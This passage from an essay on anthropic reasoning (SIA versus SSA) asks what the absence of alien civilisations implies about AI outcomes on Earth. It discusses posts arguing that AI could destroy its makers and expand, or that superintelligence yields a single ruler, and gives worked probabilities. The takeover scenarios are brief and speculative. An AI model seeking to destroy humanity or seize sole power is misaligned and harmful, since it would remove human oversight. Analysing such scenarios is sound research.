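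Finnveden assumes that no aliens are hiding here, so the result is not evidence about whether they are. Finnveden does predict that others will already have taken about 95 per cent of the space that colonists from Earth could reach. Olson (2020) likewise finds that SIA favours a high rate of expanding civilisations, limited by the fact that we exist at this date.

Cook compared the two rules in one model. With SIA, there will almost certainly be many expanding civilisations in the region we could ever affect. With SSA, applied to civilisations at our stage, there is about an 85 per cent chance of none. The SSA result reverses if planets around stars that outlive the Sun can definitely support advanced life. It also contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly used SSA and expected such civilisations. Hanson defended the original analysis in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*.

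Both rules have consequences that many people find hard to accept. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* considers whether life can spread naturally between stars. If it can, the universe might have a billion times as many civilisations, so SIA would make us confident that it can before anyone had studied microbes. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions. *Noonday argument* objects to any reasoning that penalises a theory in proportion to the number of observers it predicts, because such reasoning leads you to believe that you are the only observer.

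Finnveden prefers a third approach, anthropic decision theory, which changes how people make decisions but not the probabilities they assign. They act as if they were deciding for all their copies at once, so worlds with more copies matter more. For someone who cares about the total amount of good in the universe, this leads to the same choices as SIA, but without SIA's claim that aliens are probably common.

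Because there is no agreement on the right rule, nobody can give a single probability for N. In the example, the choice of rule matters far more than whether the probability that a lone power would interfere is 0.3 or 0.9.

### From other civilisations to Earth

Even if we knew how to count observers, we would still need a reason to apply conclusions about other civilisations to our own. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a 2026 post, does this by assuming that Earth is typical. If AI here could destroy humanity and go on to consume a planet's or a star's resources, the same should have happened in countless other places, and we should see the results. We don't, so the post argues that something is likely to halt growth first. It estimates that humanity's energy use has risen by seven orders of magnitude and will reach this limit within another five to seven orders of magnitude.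 It concludes that we should worry about the unknown limit instead of AI.

A commenter showed that someone could use the same silence to argue the opposite. Some civilisations would surely have wanted to expand, and none has arrived, so perhaps AI destroys them all. The commenter considered both arguments unsound. The original argument ignores that we see no civilisations that survived AI either, and the opposite one ignores that an AI that had destroyed its makers would probably expand too. Both also assume that there were other civilisations, which the silence makes doubtful.

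The LessWrong post on domination makes the same assumption and reaches a third conclusion. If N is true, no AI race within reach has ended, so nothing there is evidence for any of the three conclusions. We would then be certain to see no interference whether AI races nearly always end in one power or hardly ever do, so seeing none can't change the probability of either.

When N is merely likely, the silence can tell us a little. Suppose you are evenly split between two views: that superintelligence tends to produce a single ruler, and that it tends to produce several lasting powers. On either view, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody is within reach. If someone is, the first view predicts S and the second predicts M. With the original numbers, the chance of silence is

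0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.970 on the first view, and

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.168 = 0.917 on the second.

Your confidence in the first view therefore rises from 50 per cent to 51.4 per cent. If the lone power is the bolder one, your confidence falls to 49.8 per cent. The odds of 4 to 1 between S and M barely affect the forecast for Earth, because nine times out of ten there would be nobody to interfere on either view.

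Even this small change depends on treating a region like a planet. If five civilisations within reach each had a single ruler, the region would have five powers and count as M, even though each civilisation's AI race had ended in one power. One galactic ruler might also have absorbed several worlds whose AI races had ended in a balance of power. Civilisations that have survived a long time may also be unrepresentative if divided ones die out more often.

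The silence is also only weak evidence that civilisations fail after reaching our stage, because life may be extremely rare. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* notes that the self-indication assumption (SIA) seems to strengthen that evidence, because it counts heavily against life being so rare.

Someone who accepts SIA can therefore learn something about Earth from the absence of interference. In Cook's model, accepting SIA means dividing the probability of each possible expansion rate (the share of civilisations like ours that expand) by the rate itself. If you had thought rates of 1 per cent and 100 per cent equally likely, you should now think 1 per cent is 100 times as likely as 100 per cent. That would lower the probability that Earth will settle other galaxies. But it is weak evidence about how power on Earth will be divided, because a single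 ruler could forbid expansion, and rival powers could destroy each other before any of them left.
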